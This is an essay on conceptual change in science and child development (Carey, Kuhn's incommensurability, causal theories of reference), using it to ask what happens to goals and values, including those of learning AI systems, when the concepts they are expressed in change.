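# Conceptual change in science and childhood, and what it predicts for values in learning networks

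## How does changing a concept differ from learning new facts?

Conceptual change is learning that alters the concepts a person or a community thinks with, so that some of the old thoughts have no exact equivalent among the new ones. Most learning leaves those concepts unchanged. Someone who reads that the Danube flows through Vienna gains a belief about a river and a city, but still means the same thing by "river". By contrast, the physicists who gave up Aristotle's account of motion for Galileo's stopped using several of the concepts Aristotle had used to frame his physics.

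Stephen Toulmin, Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn, writing on the history and philosophy of science, made conceptual change a prominent subject in the 1950s and 1960s. Their early formulations took the extreme view that each concept in a theory gets its meaning from its relations to all the others, so any change of theory changes every concept in it. The psychologist Susan Carey reports in *Cognitive Science and Science Education* (1986) that most philosophers of science rejected this view, but that a more moderate thesis survived, in which some changes of theory alter some of the central concepts. Carey and other psychologists then asked whether children's concepts change in the same way.

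A problem from physics teaching shows why it is useful to distinguish changing a concept from learning new facts. Students are asked to draw the forces acting on a tossed coin as it rises. Even after a year of college physics, many draw both gravity and a larger upward force left over from the throw, while a Newtonian draws only gravity. The students' mistake could have two explanations. They may have the physicist's concept of force but hold a false belief about it, such as "no motion without a force", or they may be using "force" for a different concept that Newtonian mechanics has no word for.

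### Concepts, reference and ontology

A concept is a unit of thought, roughly what one word expresses, such as *animal*, *heat* or *weight*. People use concepts to reason and to sort things. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, gives the example of someone who learns that aardvarks are mammals and infers that they bear live young. The concept *mammal* also refers to certain creatures. Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing or kind it is about.

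Two people can understand a term differently and still use it to refer to the same thing. A modern chemist may define gold as the element with atomic number 79. A medieval goldsmith had no concept of atomic numbers, or of elements in that sense, yet it is natural to say that both are talking about the same metal. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, therefore splits the content of a concept into two factors: its reference, and what philosophers call its narrow content, the part of its role in a person's reasoning that helps make it the concept it is. The goldsmith surely also believed that gold was expensive, but a fall in the price would not have given him a new concept. Carey treats separating what fixes a concept's meaning from what people merely believe about the thing as an open challenge for psychology. Explanatory depth is a partial guide. A concept's core properties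 are the ones that explain the others, as biological inheritance explains why children look like their parents.

An ontology is the set of kinds and quantities that a theory, person or system takes the world to contain. Aristotle's ontology included natural places, the locations toward which things of each kind tend to move, and Galileo's did not. An ontology shift is a change in the set itself, rather than in beliefs about the kinds already in it. Some shifts disturb existing beliefs much more than others. A child who first hears of aardvarks adds a kind but keeps every older thought about animals unchanged. The shifts that matter here remove old kinds or redraw the boundaries between them.

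### Enrichment and conceptual change

Enrichment is learning new facts while one's concepts stay the same. Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, describe a 21-year-old woman who had read several vampire novels and could explain that a vampire climbs into bedrooms at night and bites women in the neck. When asked why vampires do this, she thought for a long time and answered that they "must have an inordinate fondness for necks". She had learned many facts about vampires, but the novels had not given her the idea of a creature between life and death that lives on blood.

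*Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) opens with a well-known example of conceptual change. A mother who doubted Carey's claims about young children asked her four-year-old whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said they did, and that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When she asked about worms, he paused for a long time and said, "No ...worms have short worms." He explained that babies are small and helpless and need bigger creatures to look after them, whereas a small worm can do whatever a big one can. Adults use "baby" to mean an animal's offspring, helpless or not, but the boy thought a baby had to be helpless. His mother had wrongly assumed that he meant the same thing by "dogs have baby dogs" as she would.

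Carey concedes that the anecdote alone proves little, since the boy might share the adult concept and hold odd beliefs about worms. To decide, one has to look at how a group of the child's concepts relate to one another. Her daughter Eliza, at three years and eight months, provided a clearer case: "Isn't it funny—statues aren't alive but you can still see them?" Statues puzzled Eliza because her grandfather was not alive either, and nobody could see him. The puzzle arises only for someone who has a single concept, *not alive*, where adults have one for the dead and another for the inanimate. When Carey asked preschool children for examples of things that are not alive, they named George Washington, monsters and fairies, but not tables or chairs. Telling Eliza another fact about statues did not help, and Carey's attempt to explain only left Eliza puzzled that tables and chairs were visible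 too.

Some psychologists, including Frank Keil, think enrichment can explain all of this development. In their view, a ten-year-old has the same basic concepts as a preschooler but knows far more. If so, general knowledge of animals and understanding of life and death should rise together. Johnson and Carey tested that prediction with ten people who had Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that often leaves vocabulary and memory for facts relatively strong and analytic reasoning weak. Their average verbal ability was that of a child of about eleven and a half. One set of tasks, which included naming many kinds of animal, required only concepts that preschoolers already have. The other required an understanding of life and death, and of the ideas that people are one animal among many and that an animal's origin determines its species. The participants did as well as normally developing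 children of nearly eleven on the first set, but only as well as six-year-olds on the second.

That counts against the view that all learning is enrichment, but it is not decisive, because the second set of tasks may have required more reasoning, which people with Williams syndrome find hard. Johnson and Carey tried to rule this out by matching the two sets for their general demands. They also deny that there is a sharp line between enrichment and conceptual change, and they expect intermediate cases. They expect conceptual change to take years in an individual and sometimes centuries in a science.

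### How concepts change

Differentiation replaces one concept with two or more, each covering part of what the original covered. Before Galileo, scholars used a single notion of speed for what physicists now call average velocity (the distance covered divided by the time taken) and instantaneous velocity (how fast a thing is moving at a given moment). The two are equal when motion is steady, but they can differ when it isn't. If one ball rolls at a constant 5 metres per second while a second starts from rest and gains 2 metres per second every second, then after four seconds the first has covered 20 metres and the second only 16, so the first was faster. But the second is now moving at 8 metres per second, so the second is faster. With a single concept of speed, both conclusions follow and contradict each other. Distinguishing average from instantaneous velocity removes the contradiction,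 because "faster" must then refer to one or the other.

Learning a subcategory looks similar to conceptual change but is a different process. A two-year-old may call every dog "dog" and later learn to tell poodles from collies. The child now has several words where there was one, but the old concept survives. Poodles and collies are both dogs, and an adult can believe or reject whatever the two-year-old believed about dogs in the same terms. Carey argues that when a differentiation amounts to conceptual change, the parent concept has no role in the later system and may not even make sense there. Heat and temperature are another such pair, because they are not two varieties of some broader quantity.

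Coalescence is the opposite process, in which one concept replaces two that people had thought different in kind. Aristotle counted every change over time as motion, including growth and decay, and divided motions into natural and violent (or artificial) ones. He explained natural motions, such as smoke rising and stones falling, by the place or state proper to each kind of thing. Violent motions, such as a cart moving because someone pushes it, needed another type of explanation. Galileo considered only movement through space, found no real difference between natural and violent motion, and treated both under one theory. The concept of natural place was abandoned along with the division it had served to explain.

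A third kind of change alters the structure of a concept but keeps the word and most of its everyday uses. Before Newton, people thought of weight as a property a stone had by itself. Newton reanalysed it as a relation between the stone and another body. In modern notation, the Earth's pull on the stone is W = GMm/r², where M and m are the masses of the Earth and the stone, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. The same stone weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon, though nothing in the stone has changed. In other changes, a core property and a peripheral one trade places, as when children first think helplessness makes something a baby and later think being born to a parent does.

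These changes rarely happen alone. Galileo's new concepts came with a narrower range of phenomena to explain and a new standard for what counted as an explanation, and Carey argues that none of the three makes sense without the others. Some concepts are also more open to change than others. Carey and Spelke (1996), in *Science and Core Knowledge*, argue that infants begin with a few systems of knowledge that later learning enriches but never overturns. One of these represents objects as solid things that travel on continuous paths, and it persists even in adults who have learned quantum mechanics, which contradicts it.

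### What happens to a goal when its concepts go

Suppose that someone in the old physics had promised a prize to the faster of two balls. The promise was clear to the person who made it. After Galileo distinguished average velocity from velocity at a given moment, it no longer determines a winner, even though every relevant measurement has been made. The judges could award the prize by average velocity or by velocity at the end, or they could declare the promise void. By contrast, a rule against kicking dogs doesn't change when a child learns about poodles. A preference for heavy stones also stays fairly clear after Newton's distinction between weight and mass, because on Earth the heavier stone also has more mass, but it can become ambiguous away from Earth.

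More generally, if a goal or an evaluation is expressed in concepts that learning later replaces, what does it attach to afterwards? The rest of this report is about that question, which arises both for people and for artificial neural networks that keep learning. It applies to any value-laden concept, meaning one whose use carries an evaluation or guides choice, such as *cruel* or *wrong*.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis. It occurs when an agent, human or artificial, adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. Until the agent finds some way to translate the goal, it cannot tell which outcomes would fulfil it. De Blanc proposed a mathematical method of translation. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature,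 which it understands in terms of moving atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly bounded objects, it is no longer obvious what it should try to bring about. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, gave a simpler example of a robot that collects spare change around the house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one of particles. The robot's program crashes because its goal was a function of coins and furniture, which the new model does not contain.

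People disagree about whether humans ever undergo anything like this. An entry on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of preferences. Dai is unconvinced, because a world of people and things without gods differs little from one with gods, compared with a world of particles. Dai thinks most people have never faced the hard version, and that they still value things in the everyday ontology of selves, other people and inanimate matter, consulting physics only when they need a better prediction. The robot's case also differs from human learning in its timing. Someone replaced the robot's whole model at once, whereas people revise their concepts over years and keep making evaluations with them throughout. A slow learner might carry its values over to the new concepts without ever noticing a gap, or might lose them without noticing.

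Any answer that draws on the history of science must address Greiffenhagen and Sherman's (2008) objection, in *Kuhn and conceptual change*, that Kuhn described changes in scientific communities, not in the minds of individuals. The Copernican revolution took about a century, and Copernicus himself thought he was making a modest repair to the old astronomy. This is a reason not to use Kuhn's account as a theory of how a child or a network moves from one set of concepts to the next. It is a weaker objection to comparing the concepts before and after, since one can ask whether a single notion of speed makes sense in Galileo's terms without knowing who abandoned it or how.

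Four accounts differ on what survives such a change. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990), Kuhn explains that he began from passages in old scientific texts that seem to make no sense, and concluded that modern readers misread them because the terms once had other meanings. Causal theorists of reference, such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that a word keeps referring to the kind of thing its first users applied it to, however much beliefs about that kind change. Philip Kitcher holds that a community fixes the reference of a single word in several ways at once, and that later scientists may find that these pick out different things or nothing at all. Carey and other developmental psychologists hold that children rebuild whole groups of interlocking concepts, and that an undifferentiated concept such as Eliza's *not alive* has no counterpart in the new system.

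## What did Kuhn mean by incommensurability?

In geometry, two lengths are incommensurable when no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because their ratio, 1 to √2, can't be written as a ratio of whole numbers. Anyone can still compare the two lengths as precisely as they like. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend borrowed the word in 1962 to describe successive scientific theories, and Kuhn kept revising what he meant by it until his death in 1996.

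In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "incommensurability" for several differences between scientists on opposite sides of a revolution. He thought scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared body of model achievements, concepts and methods, and that a revolution replaces one paradigm with another. Scientists on opposite sides disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. They use some of the same words differently, and in Kuhn's most disputed phrase, they "practice their trades in different worlds". Many readers took this to mean that the two sides could neither talk to each other nor choose between their theories on the evidence.

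Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how Kuhn narrowed the idea. By the 1970s he had restricted it to meaning and translation. In the 1980s he called it "local", meaning that most terms shared by two theories mean the same in both, and only a small group of interdefined terms resists translation. Sankey considers this a very different thesis from that of the 1962 book. Kuhn said he had meant the local version all along, at least about language, and McDowell (2025) also argues that the thesis was always local. Either way, the later version is more useful here because it is specific enough to apply to particular concepts.

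### The lexicon and the no-overlap principle

Kuhn's later account is about kind terms, the words a community uses to sort things. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) includes terms for natural kinds, artefacts and social kinds. In English, kind terms are roughly the nouns that can take "a" or "an", either alone, as in "a dog", or in a phrase, as in "a gold ring". A lexicon is a community's structured set of these terms. People learn many of the terms several at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that nobody can master "liquid" without also mastering "solid" and "gas".

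Members of a community need to share the same structure of kinds, but they can recognise things in different ways. In an example from an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one ornithologist may identify ducks by their beaks and another by their tails, as long as both count the same birds as ducks. Kuhn compares this to maps with different coordinate systems. Two people may give different coordinates for Chicago, but they will find the same city as long as both maps preserve the distances between places.

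Kuhn's no-overlap principle is that no two kind terms may share referents unless one kind includes the other. "Dog" and "animal" can both apply to Fido because every dog is an animal, but nothing can be both a dog and a cat. If people came across a creature that was both, they would have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word for it. Kuhn thinks the platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, was a realistic example of this problem. Zoologists can call it a mammal, but doing so somewhat changes what it means to be a mammal.

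The word "planet" shows why the principle stops people from borrowing a kind term from another theory. For Ptolemy, the planets were the bodies that wander against the background of fixed stars: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For Copernicus, they were the bodies that orbit the Sun, so he added the Earth and removed the Sun and the Moon. If a Ptolemaic astronomer kept the old kind and added the Copernican one, Mars would belong to both, though neither kind includes the other. The astronomer would expect Mars to circle the Earth as a Ptolemaic planet and the Sun as a Copernican one, and would have to give up one kind to use the other.

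The principle looks too strong as a rule for all nouns. Some pets are dogs and some dogs are strays, so "pet" and "dog" overlap without causing confusion, though neither includes the other. The principle is more plausible when each kind term carries its own expectations about the same behaviour, as the two senses of "planet" do. Evaluative concepts can also overlap, unlike "dog" and "cat". An act can be both cruel and brave, so Kuhn's argument does not automatically apply to such concepts.

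### Untranslatable but learnable

Kuhn meant something stricter by "translation" than what a professional translator does. A perfect translation would follow a manual to replace each sentence with another that is true in exactly the same situations. Translation between ordinary languages often fails this test. Kuhn takes an example from the linguist John Lyons, "The cat sat on the mat". French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*. Whenever the English sentence is true, some French sentence describes the same scene, but no single French sentence is true in all of those scenes and no others.

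The same is true of "Planets travel around the Sun". A Ptolemaic astronomer could understand the claim that six named bodies travel around the Sun. But a list of names doesn't carry the expectation, as the kind term "planet" does, that any planet discovered later will also travel around the Sun.

Kuhn thought that incommensurable theories could still be understood, and as a historian he spent much of his time learning to understand old ones. *Dubbing and Redubbing* gives the example of Max Planck's early papers on radiation, which refer to an "energy element" *hν*, a constant multiplied by a frequency. Modern readers take this to be an indivisible packet of energy, and then find passages that make no sense. Kuhn argues that before 1907 Planck meant only a mental division of a continuous range of energies, and that a physical system could have any energy in that range. The passages make sense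 once the reader learns to use the term as Planck did. Kuhn compares this to learning a foreign language, because someone who becomes bilingual may still be unable to translate between the two languages.

Bilingual speakers have to keep track of which lexicon they are using. Someone who says "the Sun is not a planet" is using the Copernican classification, but a Ptolemaic listener hears a factual mistake. *Dubbing and Redubbing* compares the older terms to "grue", a colour word that philosophers invented. On one common definition, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Philosophers understand the word, but nobody uses it to predict the colour of the next emerald. Kuhn thought historians should likewise use the old vocabulary only to describe old science. If he is right, a person can understand exactly what an old rule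 required without using its concepts to make decisions.

### Two ways to learn "mass"

Kuhn's most detailed example is how students learn the Newtonian terms "force", "mass" and "weight". Teachers show students situations in which the words apply and state laws that contain them, and definitions play almost no part. The students learn what the words mean and how the world behaves at the same time.

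Students begin with force, which they learn to measure with a spring balance. This already depends on Hooke's law, which states that the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it, and on Newton's third law, which states that the spring pulls on the load as hard as the load pulls on the spring. Students also have to unlearn the intuition, shared by children and Aristotelians, that a spinning top moves without any force. For a Newtonian, only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs no force. Kuhn still remembered the demonstration that helped him, in which a block of ice slid across a sheet of glass.

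From here there are two ways to learn "mass". The more common one starts from Newton's second law, *F = ma* (force equals mass times acceleration). If a pull of 6 newtons accelerates a block by 2 metres per second every second, its mass is 3 kilograms. The students can then discover the law of gravity by experiment, by finding that the Earth pulls on this block three times as hard as on a 1-kilogram block.

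Other students could first learn the law of gravity from their teacher, that all bodies attract one another with a force proportional to the mass of each. They hang the block on a spring balance, see that the Earth pulls on it three times as hard as on the standard kilogram, and conclude that its mass is 3 kilograms. They then discover the second law by experiment, when they apply a force of 6 newtons to the block and find that it accelerates by 2 metres per second every second.

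The two groups agree on the mass of every object and accept all the same laws. Both expect a spring balance to show a smaller reading on the Moon than on Earth, and a pan balance, which compares masses, to show the same reading in both places. Nobody would notice a difference between the groups in ordinary scientific conversation.

*Dubbing and Redubbing* then introduces an anomaly. Suppose astronomers find that the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the Earth, moves in a way that Newtonian theory does not predict. Students who learned "mass" from the second law can consider changing the law of gravity, which they regard as a discovery about the world, but they cannot easily give up the second law, because it defines "mass" for them. Students who learned the word from the law of gravity can instead revise the second law but not the law of gravity.

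If neither revision works, the physicists may have to change both laws together. Kuhn argues that they can't do this within the Newtonian lexicon, because any description it could give of a world where both laws fail would contradict itself. Scientists then have to use the old words in new ways until they have a new lexicon, as they did in moving to Einstein's physics. Some symbols in the new equations apply to the world differently, even though the equations may look like revisions of the old ones.

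Agreement on all past cases therefore does not guarantee agreement on the next one. More cases of the same kind would not distinguish the two groups, because both ways of measuring mass give the same answer in all of them. Suppose two merchants have agreed to trade ore by mass. The agreement works for every ore found so far, but suppose someone digs up one that is harder to accelerate than its weight suggests. The merchant who learned "mass" from the second law would assign it more mass than the one who learned the word from the law of gravity, and both could sincerely claim to be keeping to the agreement.

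In his thought experiment, Kuhn supposes for simplicity that each student learns in only one way. Real students learn from several of these examples together, and some may also learn to measure mass by how quickly a weight bobs on a spring. This makes their concepts more stable, because if one example turns out to be wrong, they can drop it and the others still fix the meaning of "mass". Real physicists would probably disagree less sharply than Kuhn's imaginary ones, and he offers no evidence about how firmly real physicists hold to the law they learned first.

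Kuhn did not think it mattered in itself how a person acquires a lexicon. In a footnote he says the consequences would be the same if a person inherited it or a neurosurgeon implanted it, though the surgeon would also have to implant the memory traces left by learning from examples. This partly answers Greiffenhagen and Sherman's objection that Kuhn wrote about communities and not individual minds. A community shares the structure, but each member has a lexicon that embodies it, and two members' lexicons can differ in ways that only an anomaly reveals.

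### Different concepts or different beliefs?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, questioned whether talk of different conceptual schemes makes sense. He first considered a language that we could not translate at all. To express a rival scheme, its sentences would have to be mostly true, but we understand truth in a foreign language only through translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and we can state that condition only by translating the sentence. Davidson concluded that we cannot make sense of a language that is true but wholly untranslatable.

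Davidson's argument about partial failure is closer to Kuhn's concerns. Suppose a friend sees a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and admires "that handsome yawl". A yawl looks similar but has its smaller mast further back. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for the boats that others call ketches. We decide by asking which explanation fits better with everything else the friend says and does, and we can only do this if we assume that the friend is right about most things. Davidson infers that no general principle can force us to attribute a disagreement to beliefs rather than concepts, and that no clear line separates the two. He also points out that Kuhn brilliantly describes pre-revolutionary science in post-revolutionary language, which should be impossible if the old and new science were incommensurable.

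In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), Kuhn distinguished interpretation from translation. According to Melogno (2020), he did so to answer objections from Davidson and Hilary Putnam. A historian who explains an old theory in modern English is not translating all of it, because the explanation teaches readers some of the old terms. Kuhn later argued that a conceptual scheme is not a set of beliefs, because a mind must have such a scheme before it can believe anything. He does not name Davidson there, but he puts "very notion" in quotation marks, apparently alluding to the title of Davidson's paper.

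Davidson's argument against total failure of translation does not affect this later position. Kuhn agrees that two lexicons must overlap a great deal, or nobody could learn one from the other. Davidson accepts that local failures of translation make sense against a background of success. Baldino (2007), in *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, goes further and finds no satisfactory version of the argument that works against Kuhn and Feyerabend.

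It can still be hard to tell a different concept from a strange belief, as it was with the students who drew an extra force on a rising coin. The no-overlap principle offers a partial test. If we can add the other person's term to our own lexicon without classifying the same things in conflicting ways, we have no reason to call the difference conceptual. The test requires looking at a whole group of related terms, as Carey did when she used Kuhn's idea to study children, because a single odd remark about yawls or worms is not enough to decide.

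### Comparing theories without translating them

Sankey argues that two theories are incommensurable only if some terms of one cannot be defined in the other. A difference in meaning is not enough, because it does not by itself prevent translation. If English speakers swapped the words "cat" and "dog", every old sentence would still have an exact equivalent. A language that lacks a word can also often use a phrase instead.

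One example in Kuhn's later work is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. A modern chemist can often say what an old author was describing in a particular experiment. But to explain what "phlogiston" meant, the chemist also needs the old senses of "principle" and "element", which have no modern equivalents either.

Scientists can still compare incommensurable theories if some of their terms refer to the same things. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers both referred to Mars, and each could predict where it would appear on a given night. Anyone could check their predictions by looking at the sky, without translating "planet". Sankey quotes Kuhn as accepting this in 1976, when he wrote that comparing theories requires only identifying what their terms refer to. Kuhn also used his account of lexicons to argue against Putnam's claim that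 "water" has always referred to H₂O.

Sankey uses shared reference to give a realist reading of Kuhn's remark about different worlds. On this reading, there is one world, independent of anyone's theory, and successive theories impose different categories on it. Kuhn's own position is harder to reconcile with realism. In *The Road Since Structure* he insists that the world is solid and does not change to suit anyone's wishes, but he denies that any lexicon is true or false, or that science aims to match a reality independent of minds.

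We can accept Sankey's point about comparison without settling that dispute, and it helps show what happens to goals when theories change. After the change from Ptolemy to Copernicus, an observer told to record the position of Mars every night can follow the instruction as before, but one told to record the positions of the planets has to decide whether to still include the Sun and the Moon.

### How common is it, and how sudden?

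Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, argues that nobody has given a good reason to believe the thesis. One argument he rejects infers a conflict between concepts from a change of reference. "Kid" refers to a young goat in zoology and to a child in everyday speech, but the two classifications are compatible. This example doesn't address Kuhn's later version of the thesis, which concerns kinds that partly overlap. No child is a young goat, so English speakers can keep both senses of "kid" without conflict. The two kinds called "planet", however, share five members.

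Mizrahi's treatment of phlogiston is a stronger challenge to Kuhn. Some metals gain weight when they burn, which puzzled chemists who thought that burning released phlogiston. Mizrahi suggests that they could have said the metal lost phlogiston and gained oxygen, which would have added the new concept to the old theory without replacing anything. Kuhn could have answered that the difficulty lay in the whole group of terms around "phlogiston" and not in that word alone. Even so, the example shows that dropping a term is not enough to prove that two theories are incommensurable.

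Mizrahi also objects to generalising from a few famous revolutions. He describes the search for anastomoses, the connections between arteries and veins that the ancient physician Galen's theory required. William Harvey, who argued in the seventeenth century that blood circulates, looked for them but found none. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi saw them in the lungs of frogs through a microscope. An old concept had disappeared for a time and then returned to complete the new theory. Mizrahi argues that a handful of cases cannot show what scientific change is usually like, though he does not claim that this case refutes Kuhn. He adds that if incommensurability is only occasional, it explains and predicts very little.

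The point about generalising is fair. The last step is weaker, because a rare event can still be predictable if we know the conditions that produce it. Kuhn gives one such condition. Trouble should arise when new kinds cut across old ones that people already use to form expectations. Patton defends Kuhn differently in *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, reading him as trying to explain scientific practice, with how scientists are trained as a central part of the explanation. That fits the example of "mass", in which training determines which law a physicist is willing to revise.

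The historian of science Peter Barker accepts that incommensurability occurs but argues that it develops gradually. He pictures a conceptual framework as a set of connected nodes. Scientists replace one node at a time, and the more important the node, the more serious the disruption. People on both sides can keep talking because they still share the unaffected parts. On this view, astronomers moved from Aristotle's account of the heavens to Newton's in many small stages, and historians can in principle find the arguments and evidence behind each one. Every stage may be reasonable even if the first and last frameworks are incommensurable.

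Kuhn thought that no change of lexicon is ever vast, though small changes can have large effects. But he doubted that people can always replace closely linked concepts one by one. Chemists once treated solids, liquids and gases as different chemical kinds. *Dubbing and Redubbing* argues that they could not have moved liquid water into the same category as ice and steam while keeping the old division everywhere else, so at least in this case, several concepts had to change together.

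Gradual change also raises a possibility that Davidson considered and dismissed. He imagined that we could translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson replied that we would then doubt whether we had understood the Saturnians' claim to be translating Plutonian. His answer is good for distant planets but less convincing for the history of astronomy, where books survive from the intermediate stages and each generation could read its teachers. A community that changed its concepts this way might restate its rules at every stage, find each new version faithful to the last, and end with rules its founders could not have expressed.

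## Does a term keep its reference when the theory changes?

Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers disagreed about what a planet is, but both could point to Mars. "Mars" names a single body, but most scientific terms are general, which makes it harder to say what "gold", "water" or "mass" referred to before modern chemistry and physics, and whether these words still refer to the same things. The answer matters for goals as well as theories. If "gold" has kept its reference, someone who wanted gold in 1750 wanted the same stuff as someone who wants it today, and the new chemistry has only made it easier to recognise.

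### Reference by description

According to the description theory, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. If people think of gold as a heavy yellow metal that doesn't tarnish, "gold" refers to everything that fits that description. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) uses "extension" for the set of things a term is true of. He argues against the traditional view that understanding a word is a matter of what is in the speaker's mind, and that this determines the word's extension.

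If a term refers only to what fits scientists' description, it can easily fail to refer, because those descriptions are often wrong. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, gives the example of the electron. The physicists who first experimented on electrons believed that each had a definite position and momentum at all times, which is false according to quantum mechanics. If that belief was part of the description, "electron" referred to nothing in 1900. If each term also depends on its connections with every other term in the theory, an inaccurate theory leaves all its terms without reference, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains. Scientists will probably replace today's theories too, so on this view today's terms probably fail to refer as well.

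Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, describes a dilemma about how many properties a term's referent must have. If the list is long, the term stops referring whenever scientists revise the list, but if it is short, entities that otherwise have nothing in common may all qualify.

People also refer successfully to things they can describe only very poorly. Kitcher (1982) says in *Genes* that he could not tell a weasel from a stoat, but he still refers to weasels when he says "weasel". Putnam admits that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Even so, he would be wrong to call a beech an elm, so something outside his head must help determine what "elm" refers to.

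### Naming a sample

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam proposed an alternative that philosophers usually call the causal theory of reference. Hacking, in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, warns that their theories ended up very different. But both held that a kind term gets its meaning from the things it refers to, not from a description of them.

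On Kripke's account, a term like "gold" first gets its reference when someone picks out a sample and names its kind, as in "Let's call this yellow metal 'gold'". The words "yellow metal" help people identify the sample but don't define "gold". Kripke imagines discovering that gold is really blue and that an optical illusion has made it look yellow. We would then say that gold is blue, not that there is no gold.

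Other people who learn the word need not have seen the original sample, but they must intend to use the word for whatever their teachers used it for. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark has started a new use of the name. Some of these speakers may know better than others how to recognise the kind, which Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, calls the division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold wedding rings cannot test gold, but they still want the ring to be gold and not just look like it, so they rely on jewellers and metallurgists to tell the difference.

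The extension is then everything of the same kind as the sample. Suppose someone points to a glass and says, "This liquid is water." On Putnam's account, something in any real or imagined situation is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff actually in this glass. Finding out which things are the same liquid may take centuries of research. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker will withdraw the definition. Kripke also thought a naming could go wrong. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, he required most of the sample to belong to one kind. If about half of the original sample of gold had been one substance and half another, people might have said there were two kinds of gold, or stopped using the word.

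Putnam's best-known argument for this account is about Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from H₂O. A speaker on Earth and an exact double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings, but "water" would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If Putnam is right, two people in the same mental state can want different things when they ask for water.

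The theory fits the case of gold best. Putnam maintains that the word, along with its Greek and Latin equivalents, has had practically the same extension for two thousand years. He imagines a piece of metal, X, that passes every test for gold known to Archimedes but fails a modern one. Archimedes would have called X gold, and he would have been wrong. One objection is that this judges Archimedes by a theory he had never heard of. Putnam replies that we could have shown him experiments in which X behaved unlike his other gold, for example by separating into two metals when melted, and he would have concluded that X might not be gold. On this view, a king who ordered a crown of pure gold and received one made of X did not get what he wanted, even if nobody alive could have told him.

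Kuhn accepted that the causal theory comes very close to working for "gold". The metal is widespread, useful and easy to recognise, and most languages have a word for it. One property, having atomic number 79, is enough to pick out the samples that people have always called gold. But Kuhn qualified this in a note to *Dubbing and Redubbing*, because people in antiquity thought that metals ripened in the earth, changing gradually from lead through iron and silver to gold. On that view there is no sharp line between gold and not-gold. Kuhn says that ancient speakers were therefore not always simply mistaken when they applied the word to samples that we would reject.

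### Which kind, and does it exist?

Any sample belongs to many kinds. A person who points to a tiger and names its kind is also pointing to a mammal, a carnivore and a vertebrate, and contact with the animal doesn't determine which of these kinds the new word refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker must name the animal *as* a tiger. Kripke's requirement that most of the sample belong to one kind doesn't help, since every tiger in a sample of tigers is also a mammal. Kitcher answers that the speaker would refuse to apply the word to horses and wolves, and that the word refers to the kind that best fits such dispositions. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up part of the original idea, because what the speaker has in mind now helps to fix the reference.

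Reference is too easy if a term can be introduced for whatever causes an observed effect. Almost everything has some cause, so hardly any such term could fail to refer. Suppose chemists had introduced "phlogiston" for whatever causes combustion. Oxygen plays a large part in combustion, so "phlogiston" would have referred to oxygen all along, and "phlogiston exists" would be true. Hao adapts an example from the philosopher Berent Enç to show that the namer also needs some information about the cause. A gardener finds his lettuces destroyed and names whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning he finds a broken teacup. Unless he has inferred something about the culprit, perhaps from tooth marks or footprints, he has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke the cup.

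Putnam tried to exclude phlogiston with his principle of the benefit of the doubt. Under this principle, if a speaker's description turns out to be false, we should assume that the speaker would have accepted a reasonable correction. Niels Bohr's early description of electrons was wrong, but he later corrected it, so he was referring to electrons from the start. Putnam thought that no reasonable correction could turn a description of phlogiston into a description of oxygen. Hao objects that Putnam gave no test for deciding which corrections are reasonable.

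### Water in 1750

Kuhn's main objection is to Putnam's claim that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750. Ice and steam are also H₂O, but chemists at the time did not count them as water, because they classed solids, liquids and gases as different chemical kinds. They considered water an elementary body that was liquid by nature, and some used "water" to mean liquid in general. Chemists did not reorganise their categories to allow one substance to exist in all three states until the 1780s.

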